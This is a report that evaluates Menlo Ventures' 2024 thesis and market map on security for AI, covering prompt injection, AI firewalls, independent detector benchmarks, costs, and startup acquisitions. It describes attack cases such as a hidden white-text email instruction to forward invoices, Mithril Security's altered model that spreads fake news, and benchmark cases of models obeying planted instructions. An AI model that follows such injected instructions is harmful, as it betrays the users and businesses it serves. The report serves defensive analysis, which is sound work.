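# Menlo Ventures' "Security for AI" thesis and market map

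## What did Menlo Ventures argue in February 2024?

"Security for AI: The New Wave of Startups Racing to Secure the AI Stack" is a blog post that Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, published on 6 February 2024. It is about protecting the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that businesses buy and build. Menlo argued that existing security products could not protect the newest AI systems, that businesses were holding back as a result, and that startups would fill the gap. The post came with a market map, a chart that sorts the companies in a market into labelled categories.

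A venture capital firm uses money from investors such as foundations and endowments to buy shares in young companies, hoping a few will grow enough to pay for the rest. Menlo is 50 years old, and in June 2026 it raised $3 billion, its largest sum ever, as Dina reported in *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* (2026). Four of its investors wrote the post. Rama Sekhar was a new partner covering cybersecurity, AI and cloud infrastructure, and Feyza Haskaraman was a principal and former engineer. Another partner, Venky Ganesan, sat on the boards of security companies including Abnormal Security and BitSight.

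An investment thesis sets out how a firm expects a market to develop and what it therefore plans to fund. Menlo's is also an advertisement. It promised to identify where the firm would invest, and ended by asking founders building security products for AI to get in touch. Wanting to attract founders gives Menlo a reason to describe the problem as large and the opportunity as open, so its claims need checking against other evidence.

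### Language models and prompt injection

The systems at issue are large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to read and produce language. A business that adopts one usually connects it to internal documents or customer records, and may also let it use other software, for instance to send email or look up an account.

An LLM processes the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from content. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by writing text that makes the model follow their instructions. Suppose a company uses an assistant to summarise incoming mail, and an outsider sends a message that includes, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward recent invoices to another address. The employee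 can't see the instruction, but the model processes it and may forward the invoices. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker hid the instruction in material the model reads instead of typing it into the chat.

Conventional security software mostly looks for known malicious files, suspicious network addresses or odd traffic patterns, so it has little to match when an attack is written as a polite sentence in English.

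### The argument

Menlo argued that LLMs need large volumes of sensitive company data, "employ self-learning that is difficult to control", and operate in places where people make mistakes. Attackers also have AI and are producing new threats faster than before. Each new model a company installs gives them another target.

The phrase about self-learning is imprecise. Most businesses in early 2024 used models that had already finished training, and reading a document does not change such a model. Menlo's survey from three months earlier, *2023: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2023), found that only 10% of businesses trained models from scratch, and that 19% of AI adopters fine-tuned them, or trained an existing model further on their own data. More adopters (31%) used retrieval, in which software finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model. Sensitive data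 does reach the model that way, so the concern is still valid, but the risk comes mainly from what the model can read and who receives its answers.

The post then says, "Securing these models using current tools is impossible", but offers no test of any existing product. The claim is plausible for prompt injection, for the reason given above. It is much less plausible for stolen passwords or tampered software components, which the post also lists as dangers, because security companies have dealt with them for decades.

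Menlo then argued that companies were cautious because they could not secure the models, so adoption had "failed to keep up with the hype". It expected new companies to solve this problem and sorted them into three groups by what they offer. Governance products catalogue an organisation's AI systems and their owners and score the risks. Observability products log who uses a model, what goes in and what comes out. Security products block or detect attacks. The map divides the field further into ten product categories. Menlo expected businesses to adopt governance first, then observability, then security. But it also called threats to externally accessible models "imminent" and expected AI firewalls, software that checks a model's inputs and outputs, to counter them. These two claims are in tension, since a company facing an imminent attack would be unlikely to buy governance products first.

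In an interview with the technology site VentureBeat, Sekhar compared foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell, with the public cloud services of 12 to 15 years earlier, when Amazon and Microsoft began renting out computing power. He pointed to the "massive value creation that spawned after that new foundation was created". On this view, other firms, including security firms, build businesses on top of the foundation models. Sekhar and Haskaraman also wanted security for AI to become a normal part of how companies write and release software.

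The comparison explains why an investor would look for security startups early. It doesn't show who would earn the revenue, since a cloud provider or an established security company can add protection to what it already sells. Three months earlier, Menlo had also used the comparison to predict that businesses would adopt generative AI slowly, as they had adopted the cloud.

### Real attacks and demonstrations

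Menlo described risks that arise while a company builds a model, risks that arise while people use it, and the risk that someone steals its weights. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying its developer and can try to remove its safeguards. Menlo cited no actual theft, but it noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both discussed the need to protect their weights from thieves who use stolen credentials or compromised suppliers.

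For attacks on a model in use, the authors drew on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guides to common software weaknesses. They picked out four entries:

- prompt injection
- insecure output handling, where other software trusts whatever the model produces
- disclosure of sensitive information
- insecure plugin design, where the tools attached to a model accept dangerous requests

The list names things that can go wrong. It is no record of how often they do.

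Menlo cited only one real attack. It wrote that in November 2023 OpenAI confirmed a denial-of-service attack that caused several outages of ChatGPT and of the interface through which other companies' software reaches its models. A denial-of-service attack floods a service with requests until it can't respond to genuine users. Any website can suffer one, and companies were buying protection against them long before LLMs existed. The incident shows that AI companies attract attackers, but it is weak evidence that AI needs a new kind of defence.

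The two examples that involved weaknesses specific to LLMs were both demonstrations. At the 2023 Black Hat security convention, researchers used indirect prompt injection to make ChatGPT trick users into giving up sensitive information. Menlo called this compromise "synthetic". In the other example, the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, a freely available language model, to produce fake news in response to certain prompts. Mithril put the altered model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and by Menlo's account nobody noticed until Mithril announced what it had done. Businesses could have downloaded the model in the meantime, though Menlo named none that did.

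A demonstration is good evidence that an attack is possible, and Mithril's also suggests that users of shared models were not checking them closely. These findings don't show how likely a company is to be attacked or what the damage would cost, and a buyer needs to know both to decide how much to spend on protection.

### Did security fears hold businesses back?

Menlo supported its claim about cautious buyers with its 2023 survey of 453 executives in the United States and Europe, but the survey supports the claim only in part. According to VentureBeat's interview with Sekhar and Haskaraman, executives named unproven return on investment as the most significant barrier to adoption, followed by data privacy and the belief that company data is hard to use with AI. VentureBeat's earlier coverage of the survey also listed a shortage of AI talent, poor fit with existing systems and limited explainability.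 Neither account mentions attacks on models. Tim Tully, a Menlo partner, explained the delay by saying that in many cases "the dollars aren't there".

Data privacy overlaps with security but is broader. A hospital that doesn't expect anyone to attack a model may still fear that the model's provider will keep patients' records. A contract could settle that fear where an AI firewall would not.

Other surveys of the early market disagree, partly because they asked different questions. IBM found that executives' top barriers to generative AI were cybersecurity (53%), privacy (51%) and accuracy (47%), which is close to what Menlo claimed. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, found that cybersecurity and data privacy were the risks companies focused on most, but its respondents named a lack of skilled staff, cost and the lack of a clear business case as the main barriers to going ahead. In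 O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a survey from November 2023, the biggest obstacle was finding a suitable use, and 67% of respondents said their companies were already using the technology. Together, the surveys suggest that executives worried a good deal about security but many went ahead anyway.

Menlo Ventures names each of its annual survey reports after the year. *2024* (2024) drew on a survey of 600 American IT decision-makers. Respondents blamed implementation costs in 26% of failed pilots, data privacy in 21%, disappointing returns in 18% and technical problems such as invented answers in 15%. Among companies that switched from one LLM to another, security and safety was the most common reason, given by 46%, followed by price at 44% and performance at 42%. These results are consistent with security influencing which model a company buys more than whether it buys one.

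Spending is the other test of Menlo's thesis. Menlo has revised its estimates in almost every report, so the table below has a column for each report and a row for each year the estimates cover.

| Year of spending | 2023 report | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.5bn | $2.3bn | $1.7bn | $1.7bn |
| 2024 | – | $13.8bn | $11.5bn | $8.5bn |
| 2025 | – | – | $37bn | $33bn |
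| 2026 | – | – | – | $176.8bn |

At least some of the revisions come from changes in definition. Menlo Ventures stopped counting inference, the computing that runs a finished model, in *2025* (2025). Its *2026* (2026) counts only "deployment" spending, and the $4 billion removed from the 2025 figure matches what Menlo had earlier attributed to model-training infrastructure. The newest number is also a projection of September 2026's spending rate over twelve months, not a year's total, as the journalist 岳 (2026) explained in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, published in a Chinese business newspaper. Other analysts use much broader definitions. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares Menlo's $37 billion for 2025 with $307 billion from the research firm IDC and almost $1.5 trillion from Gartner.

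Spending grew steeply by any of Menlo's definitions. By the latest one, it rose fivefold in 2024, the year of the post, and about a hundredfold between 2023 and September 2026. Most businesses probably bought before LLM security was solved. If they had been waiting for a solution, they would have had to find one within months of Menlo's saying the problem was impossible to solve with the tools they had.

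The figures are also consistent with a weaker claim, that spending would have grown even faster without the fear. Menlo's 2025 survey can't be used to test this, because its 495 respondents came from companies already using AI, which excludes any that stayed away for security reasons. Rising spending doesn't mean that hesitant companies have started using AI, either. *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported Menlo's finding that spending was growing much faster than the number of organisations paying, as customers moved from buying access for employees to funding work by AI agents, which choose and carry out actions with software tools. Agents may also be making security a bigger concern. In a later KPMG survey, 75% of leaders ranked security, compliance and auditability as their top requirements for deploying agents, and 60% did not let agents access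 sensitive data without human oversight.

### Menlo's interests

An asterisk in the post marks Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as a Menlo investment. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that Menlo first invested in 2023 and had put in roughly $1 billion by June 2026. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Menlo's stake was worth about $25 billion at the offer price. Seyfferth (2026), in *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert*, cites a Reuters estimate that Menlo held about 1.5% of the company, worth more than $20 billion.

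Anthropic earns its money by selling LLMs to businesses, so Menlo gains when businesses stop worrying about security and buy. Its stake in Anthropic also gives Menlo an interest in the results of its annual surveys, in which it estimates the size of the market and Anthropic's share of it (55% of business spending on direct access to models in 2026).

However, Menlo declared no stake in the 19 startups the post recommends, and none of them carries the asterisk. It said it was "eager to invest" in teams like theirs, and it listed five older security companies in its portfolio, including Abnormal Security and BitSight, as proof of its experience in the field.

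## What products are on the map, and how well do they work?

A copy of the map on Dealroom, a startup database, shows 33 companies in ten categories, with some companies under names they adopted later. The text of the post describes 19 startups. The table below groups them by the work Menlo Ventures said they did, so a company can appear more than once.

| Category | What the products do | Startups described in the text |
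|---|---|---|
| Governance | Catalogue AI systems and their owners, score risks | Cranium, Credo |
| Observability | Log access, inputs and outputs | Helicone, CalypsoAI |
| Detection and response | Spot unusual behaviour that may be an attack | HiddenLayer, Lasso Security |
| Continuous red teaming | Attack the customer's own system repeatedly to find weaknesses | Lakera, Adversa |
| AI firewall | Check prompts and answers, block or edit some of them | Robust Intelligence, Lakera, Prompt Security |
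| Data leak protection | Stop sensitive data passing into or out of a model | Nightfall, Private AI |
| Vulnerability scanning and monitoring | Look for flaws in code before launch and in models after it | Protect AI, Giskard |
| PII redaction | Remove personal details from stored data | Private AI, Kobalt Labs |
| Synthetic data | Generate artificial records to replace real ones | Tonic, Gretel |
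| Federated learning | Train a model without collecting the data in one place | DynamoFL, FedML |

Menlo's text sometimes describes a company differently from how the map categorises it. The map lists HiddenLayer under governance, but Menlo describes it in the text as detection and response. The map lists Lakera under red teaming, though Menlo also praises it as a firewall. This is partly because, as Menlo noted, companies were quickly adding features from neighbouring categories. The categories are therefore more useful for seeing what kinds of product a business can buy than for finding out what a particular company sells.

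### Finding, watching and testing AI systems

A governance product catalogues the AI systems an organisation bought as well as those it built. A tool that reads job applications would get a higher risk score than one that drafts slogans. Without the catalogue, a security team may not know which systems need protection, though the catalogue itself doesn't block attacks.

Observability products help staff trace mistakes as well as misuse. If one customer's details turn up in another's chat, staff can search the log to find out how. The log then contains sensitive data, so the company has to protect it too.

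Detection and response products look for suspicious patterns across many requests. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends this kind of monitoring. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed attempts to use a tool can be an early warning.

Red teaming products send test attacks automatically and can repeat them whenever the system changes. According to SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026), Lasso said its red team retrieved every patient record at a global healthcare provider and could alter prescriptions. Customers learn what to fix from a finding like that, but they learn less from a test that finds nothing, because a real attacker may try an attack the test didn't include.

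Vulnerability scanners examine software before a company uses it. Menlo considered them essential for businesses that build on freely available models, which it said can have thousands of vulnerabilities. But a scanner that looks for dangerous code would probably have missed the model that Mithril Security altered to produce fake news, because Mithril changed what the model had learned and didn't need to add malicious code.

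### Protecting the data

Redaction software finds names, account numbers and similar details and replaces them with placeholders. "Anna Reyes, account 30417, disputes a charge" becomes "NAME, account NUMBER, disputes a charge". If someone later steals the text, or the model repeats it, those details won't be in it. Redaction works less well on details with no standard form, such as "the mayor's youngest daughter", which identifies one person without naming her. Removing personal details also doesn't protect a trade secret or an unannounced merger, so data leak protection products look for other kinds of confidential material too.

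Synthetic data products learn the patterns in real records and generate artificial ones. A bank could train a fraud model only on invented transactions that resemble its customers'. However, the generator must learn from real data, and it may reproduce an unusual record almost exactly. If the company prevents this by smoothing out unusual records, the model may learn less about rare cases, which are often the important ones in fraud. Synthetic training data also doesn't protect the real documents that employees paste into a finished model.

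Federated learning keeps each organisation's data where it is. A central server sends out a model, each participant trains it on its own records, and the server combines the results and repeats the process. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced the standard way of combining them, called Federated Averaging:

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the set of model parameters (weights) from participant k, n_k is the number of records that participant has, and n is the total number of records. Suppose a hospital with 300 records gets 0.8 for one parameter, and a clinic with 100 records gets 0.4. The hospital's value counts three times as much because the hospital has three times as many records, so the new shared value is (300/400 × 0.8) + (100/400 × 0.4) = 0.7.

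The participants need to start from the same model. When the researchers averaged two digit-recognition models with different starting points, the result was bad, but with a shared starting point, the average made smaller errors than either model alone.

The parameters can still leak information about the records. Suppose the clinic trains on a single patient, using a simple model that predicts risk as a × age + b. In one step of ordinary training, the change to a equals the change to b multiplied by the patient's age, so anyone who sees both changes can divide the first by the second to get the age. This is much harder with many patients and a large model, but parameters can still reveal details of individual records, especially unusual ones. Participants can make leaks less likely by adding random noise to their results, which usually makes the model a little less accurate.

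### How an AI firewall handles a prompt

Menlo was "especially excited" about AI firewalls, which operate while people use a model. Suppose a bank customer types, "I'm Anna Reyes, account 30417. Why did you charge me twice?"

1. **Input check.** The firewall replaces the name and account number with placeholders. A classifier, usually a small model trained to tell attacks from harmless text, then gives the message a score. If the score is above a threshold, the firewall blocks the message. This one scores low and passes.
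2. **Model.** The bank's software adds its own instructions, the fee policy and recent transactions, and the LLM writes an answer. The firewall should check this added material too, because an attacker could have hidden an instruction in it, for instance in the reference line of a payment.
3. **Output check.** The firewall searches the answer for other customers' details or harmful content, and edits or blocks it if necessary.
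4. **Log.** The system stores the message, the scores, the firewall's decisions and the answer, so that staff can investigate later.

LiteLLM's *Lasso Security*, a guide to using Lasso's product with software that connects applications to models, describes a similar arrangement. Lasso can mask personal data in messages before they reach the model and in the model's replies, and it blocks only harmful content.

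Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless messages, which vastly outnumber attacks in most businesses.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts. These figures are invented, but the filter's accuracy would look good in marketing material.

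The filter catches 95 attacks and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,094 alerts, only 95 are real, or about 0.9%. At one minute per alert, reviewing them would take 168 staff hours a day. If the firewall blocked every flagged prompt automatically, it would turn away the 9,999 harmless prompts too.

Reducing false alarms would change that ratio far more than catching the last five attacks. If the filter flagged only 0.01% of harmless prompts, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of all alerts would be real.

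The same arithmetic explains why "accuracy" is a poor measure. In the example above, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. Lasso Security's website advertises 99.8% accuracy, the vendor's own figure, without giving the mix of attacks and harmless prompts behind it. Buyers need separate figures for the attacks a product catches and the harmless prompts it flags.

### What independent tests found

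*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured both for 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated filters and general LLMs asked to act as filters. None of the three authors works for a company that sells such products, whereas an earlier comparison was published by a vendor, Guardrails AI, whose own products led most categories.

The researchers tested prompt injection detection on two public collections with 2,228 prompts, about four-fifths of them harmless. Lakera's filter caught the most attacks, 95.6%, but it also flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. PIGuard, a freely available detector, caught 92.1% and flagged only 0.3%. LLM Guard, from Protect AI, also raised few false alarms but caught only about 59% to 67% of attacks. No general LLM caught more than 69.2%, though the researchers had asked these models to look for harmful requests, and asking about injection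 might have produced better results.

Lakera also raised false alarms on prompts that didn't resemble attacks. In a separate test of harmful requests, its default settings flagged 20.3% of 300 harmless everyday prompts, while none of the other 23 systems flagged more than 2.3%. Customers could presumably adjust the settings, but the result still reflects poorly on a product that Menlo singled out.

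PIGuard, which looks like the best choice from these results, did much worse on the text that software tools return to AI agents, such as calendar entries and bank records. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors on this kind of text. Liu collected outputs that were certain to be harmless by running the correct sequence of tool requests from two existing tests, AgentDojo and τ-bench, then planted attacks in those outputs. In the table, the false-alarm columns use each detector's normal threshold, and the detection columns use a threshold that limits false alarms to 1%.

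| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Meta Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

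PIGuard gave the harmless message "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. An agent usually needs several tool outputs to finish a job, so a single false alarm can stop it. Protect AI's detector would have stopped 69% of the AgentDojo tasks even with no attacker present.

Yet PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on a third test, BIPIA, with false alarms again limited to 1%. Liu found that PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not on the attacks used in the test. Horizon-Labs did best on the two agent tests without training on either, but its training examples had a similar format, with instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Detectors may therefore score high mainly because a test resembles their training data. A company can better judge how a product will perform by testing it on the company's own traffic.

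The newest detectors in the table are much better than Protect AI's from 2024, so these products are improving. But Liu did not test commercial services such as Lakera's, and both agent tests are simulations. Detection rates would be lower against an attacker who adapted to the detector.

Harmless text about security is especially hard to classify. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a detector with an F1 score above 0.98. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are real. The detector still blocked about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so an ordinary business would see fewer errors, but a company's security staff might see many. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem for any of the three detectors they trained. Training on harmless prompts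 that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but many remained on the public ones.

Using a leading LLM as the checker doesn't remove the trade-off either. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages and found that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models, but it still wrongly flagged 3.8% to 4.8% of harmless pages. The results are a good argument for a separate check, though, because in 74% of the cases where a model obeyed a hidden instruction while doing a task, that model had recognised the attack when asked only to look for one.

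### What it costs to check everything

A company that uses a second LLM as its filter pays for another model call on every request. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a filter as powerful as the main model makes every prompt slower and more expensive. Waibl and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost $1.05 per thousand prompts, while PIGuard took 0.21 seconds and cost about 7 cents. At a million prompts, that is roughly $1,050 a day for GPT-5.2 and $66 for PIGuard. Ministral 3B, a small LLM, cost less than PIGuard, at about 4 cents per thousand prompts, but took 0.44 seconds per prompt.

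Lasso says this cost leads most large companies to inspect only part of their AI traffic. Ophir Dror, Lasso's co-founder, told SiliconANGLE that having agents oversee other agents is a great idea "unless you are the one paying the bill". In September 2026, Lasso launched LEAP, a filter that runs on ordinary server processors instead of the graphics chips that LLMs usually need. A second product, RAPID, uses a language model for the few decisions that need judgement, and software routes each request to one of the two.

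Inspecting only some traffic lets many attacks through. If the company in the earlier example checked a random tenth of its prompts with a filter that catches 95% of attacks, it would catch about 9 or 10 of the 100 attacks each day. A cheaper filter that caught only 80% but checked every prompt would catch 80. It would also produce more false alarms, since it would examine ten times as many harmless prompts.

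By Lasso's own measurements, LEAP returns a verdict in under five milliseconds and handles thousands of times as much traffic as existing filters. Waibl and colleagues found that dedicated filters were usually faster than LLMs but not always cheaper, though they did not test LEAP. Buyers also need to know how often a filter raises false alarms, because a fast filter can still have a high false-positive rate.

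### Can a product prevent prompt injection?

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. An LLM has no such separation, so he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

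A firewall can reduce the number of successful attacks, but its customer still has to plan for the ones that get through. Red Hat likewise calls filters "at best a safety net". These limits weaken Menlo's expectation that new companies would secure what existing tools could not.

David C recommends limiting what the model can do with ordinary software rules that don't rely on an LLM. When a model reads something from an outsider, it should have no more permissions than that outsider. An assistant that summarises incoming mail would then be unable to forward invoices, even if an email contained hidden instructions to do so. This would also make the assistant less useful, since employees may want it to forward invoices.

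*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the NCSC gave similar advice about AI agents in August 2026. The agency told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. They should run higher-risk agents in isolated environments, give each one only the access its task requires, and be able to halt it immediately. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

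## What happened to the companies on the map?

By December 2026, other businesses had bought at least ten of the 33 companies on Menlo's map, and parts of two more. Six others were still selling products that year, apparently as independent companies. It is unclear what happened to the remaining 15, so more may have been sold.

| Company | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Flow Security | CrowdStrike bought it | March 2024 |
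| Robust Intelligence | Cisco bought it | 2024 |
| Hazy | SAS bought its main software assets | November 2024 |
| Gretel | Nvidia reportedly bought it | March 2025 |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks bought it | July 2025 |
| Humanloop | Team joined Anthropic, platform closed | August–September 2025 |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne bought it | 2025 |
| CalypsoAI | F5 bought it | 2025 |
| Lakera | Check Point bought it | 2025 |
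| Helicone | Mintlify bought it, service in maintenance mode | March 2026 |
| Mostly AI | Syntho bought its trademark and related assets | June 2026 |
| TrojAI | A10 Networks bought it | June 2026 |
| HiddenLayer | Independent, raised $100m | September 2026 |
| Lasso Security | Independent, raised $30m | September 2026 |
| Cranium | Independent, bought Aiceberg | May 2026 |
| Nightfall | Independent, reported record sales | Mid-2026 |
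| Credo AI | Independent | 2026 |
| Private AI | Still selling its product, now as Limina | August 2026 |
| Adversa, DynamoFL, FedML, Giskard, Kobalt Labs, Tonic | Unclear | – |
| Nine companies that Menlo's text doesn't describe | Unclear | – |

The acquisitions began within a month of Menlo's post, when CrowdStrike agreed to buy Flow Security. Flow's software tracks sensitive data as it moves between cloud services and applications.

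Hazy and Mostly AI, which made synthetic data, sold only parts of their businesses. A dozen Hazy employees moved to the analytics company SAS along with the software, according to *SAS acquires software that generates fake data*. Syntho, a competitor, took over the Mostly AI name, according to Numeum's *MOSTLY AI* (2026). Companies often sell parts when they can't find a buyer for the whole, though neither SAS nor Syntho gave that as the reason.

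Among the independents, HiddenLayer (2026) reported that its annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year and that it had signed more than 50 new customers. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company's latest round brought its total funding to over $155 million. Lasso told SiliconANGLE that its revenue had grown by more than 500%, and it lists BMW and the US Department of Homeland Security as customers. Nightfall reported a quarter up 241% on the year before. None of the three gave its revenue in dollars, and a young company can grow this fast and still be small.

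### What happened to the products?

When a company is sold, its customers may gain a better-funded supplier or lose the product. Humanloop (2025), which made tools for building and testing LLM applications, announced on 13 August 2025 that its platform would close on 8 September. Customers had 26 days to export their data before losing it permanently.

Helicone's customers fared better when the company joined Mintlify. In *Helicone is joining Mintlify* (Gottdank, 2026), Helicone's co-founder promised to keep the service running "for the foreseeable future", with security updates and support for new models, but the team moved on to Mintlify's own products. Helicone had logged traffic for 16,000 organisations, but such wide use was not enough to keep it independent.

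Security companies more often added their acquisitions to a larger product. Palo Alto Networks put Protect AI's scanning and red teaming into Prisma AIRS, its package of AI security tools. A10 Networks is adding TrojAI's technology to its own security products, and TrojAI's 22 employees are staying in Saint John, Canada, its founders told Entrevestor.

### What did the buyers pay?

Eight established vendors bought AI security startups within 18 months, according to *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, a 2025 analysis by the research firm Forrester. Five of the eight startups were on Menlo's map.

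| Buyer | Startup | Price | What the buyer wanted to add | On the map? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650m | A new AI security package | Yes |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500m (estimate) | Checks on AI models | Yes |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300m–350m | AI governance | No |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300m | Guardrails for LLMs and agents | Yes |
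| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260m | Detection of attacks on AI | No |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250m | Monitoring of generative AI use | Yes |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180m | Defences for models in use | Yes |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105m | Risk management for AI | No |

Buyers paid about $1.88 billion in total for the five companies from the map. About $1.05 billion of that was for Robust Intelligence, Lakera and Prompt Security, the three firewall makers that Menlo Ventures singled out.

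Most of these prices are uncertain. Paladin Capital Group, which had invested in CalypsoAI, disclosed that F5 agreed to pay $180 million for the company. But Palo Alto Networks (2025) gave no price when it completed its purchase of Protect AI, and SentinelOne's law firm, Fenwick, gave none when it announced the Prompt Security deal. *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition* (Purushotham, 2025), from Lakera's investor Citi Ventures, also gives no price.

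Gretel's price also comes from a press report. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia reportedly acquires Gretel for $320M+ to strengthen AI training tools* (2025), two anonymous sources told Wired that the price exceeded $320 million, Gretel's last valuation. The buyers of Flow Security, Hazy and TrojAI did not disclose what they paid. Lagonsin's *A10 Networks buys TrojAI to boost AI security tools* (2026) reports A10's statement that TrojAI would not materially affect its 2026 results, which suggests a small deal.

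These were respectable results for investors. CalypsoAI had raised a little over $40 million and sold for more than four times that. Gretel had raised $65.5 million and sold for about five times that, if the report is right. The investors' returns would have been lower, because founders and employees usually own part of the company.

### Did businesses buy governance first?

Spending estimates from the research firm Gartner (2026) give little support to Menlo's predicted order of governance, then observability, then security. Each figure in the 2025 column below is Gartner's 2026 figure divided by one plus the growth rate. For governance platforms, which grew 77.4%, that is $275 million / 1.774 = $155 million.

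| Segment | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $279m | $508m | $851m |
| AI usage control | $232m | $433m | $749m |
| AI governance platforms | $155m | $275m | $462m |
| AI gateways | $139m | $251m | $429m |
| Other | $744m | $1,368m | $2,292m |
| Total | $1,549m | $2,835m | $4,783m |

Governance's share of spending stays at about 10% in all three years, and application security was already well ahead in 2025. If businesses had started with governance and then moved on, that share should have begun high and fallen. However, these figures would not include any early wave of governance buying in 2024. Gartner's segments also don't match Menlo's groups. None is called observability, and almost half the money is in "other".

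The result depends heavily on what counts as governance. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (February 2026) put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million, nearly as much as the $508 million for application security. The August figure of $275 million covers only governance platforms, so it may reflect a narrower definition, or Gartner may have lowered its estimate.

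Even perfect spending figures would not show which product companies bought first. Suppose 100 companies each subscribe to a governance product for $20,000 a year in 2024 and add a firewall for $100,000 a year in 2025. In 2025 they spend $2 million on governance and $10 million on firewalls, although they all bought governance first.

Gartner also surveyed 360 organisations in 2025 and found that those with a governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to be highly effective at AI governance. This doesn't show the order in which organisations bought products either, and those that already took governance seriously may have been more likely to buy a platform. A better test would be to ask the same companies which products they bought and when.

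Startup acquisitions are a poor substitute, because a vendor that already has a governance product doesn't need to buy one. Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, which often build on systems those vendors already sell, while startups crowd into application security and usage control. Some governance deals also involve buyers outside the security industry. AuditBoard, which sells audit and compliance software, bought the governance startup FairNow, according to its law firm, MoFo (2025). Forrester's list of security vendors would not include a deal like that.

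Counting products has a similar problem. It shows what vendors offer, but a category with few products could have more customers than one with many. In a 2026 catalogue of 239 products that defend AI systems, almost half protect data in use, such as prompts and the documents a model retrieves. Few cover governance, but the catalogue excludes general governance tools, and governance depends more on people's decisions than on software. Only nine products help a company respond to an attack, and only two help it recover from one.

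Totals also depend on the rules for inclusion. Prompt Security's *About this Map & Methodology* (2026) counted 294 vendors in its directory in June 2026, while the directory's front page, *AI Security Startups Map*, gives 466. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists governance vendors in a separate directory, *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026).

Menlo's prediction therefore remains unproven, and the spending figures are some evidence against it. They fit better with Menlo's other claim, that threats to models in use were more urgent.

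### Do the sales vindicate the map?

Menlo expected startups to build protections that existing products lacked, and their acquisitions suggest that they did. Forrester argued that older security tools couldn't deal with prompt injection, tampered models or leaks through AI, and that vendors bought startups instead of building the missing protections themselves. The acquisitions have continued since, and AI developers are now buying startups too. Proofpoint, an established security company, bought Acuvity in February 2026 (Proofpoint, 2026). In March, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which tests AI systems for weaknesses (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

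An acquisition is weaker evidence that customers wanted the product. Forrester noted that buyers also wanted skilled staff and, above all, didn't want to be the only major vendor without something to offer in AI security. Founders also had reason to sell early, because their customers' security budgets were tight. Some of the sales had little to do with security. Nvidia bought Gretel, whose software fitted with the tools Nvidia already made for generating synthetic data to train LLMs.

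The sales are also consistent with security for AI becoming a feature of products businesses already own, leaving little room for separate companies. Forrester told security chiefs to expect prompt filtering and model scanning inside their existing security platforms. PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) found that vendors that cover only one or two segments struggle to reach lasting scale.

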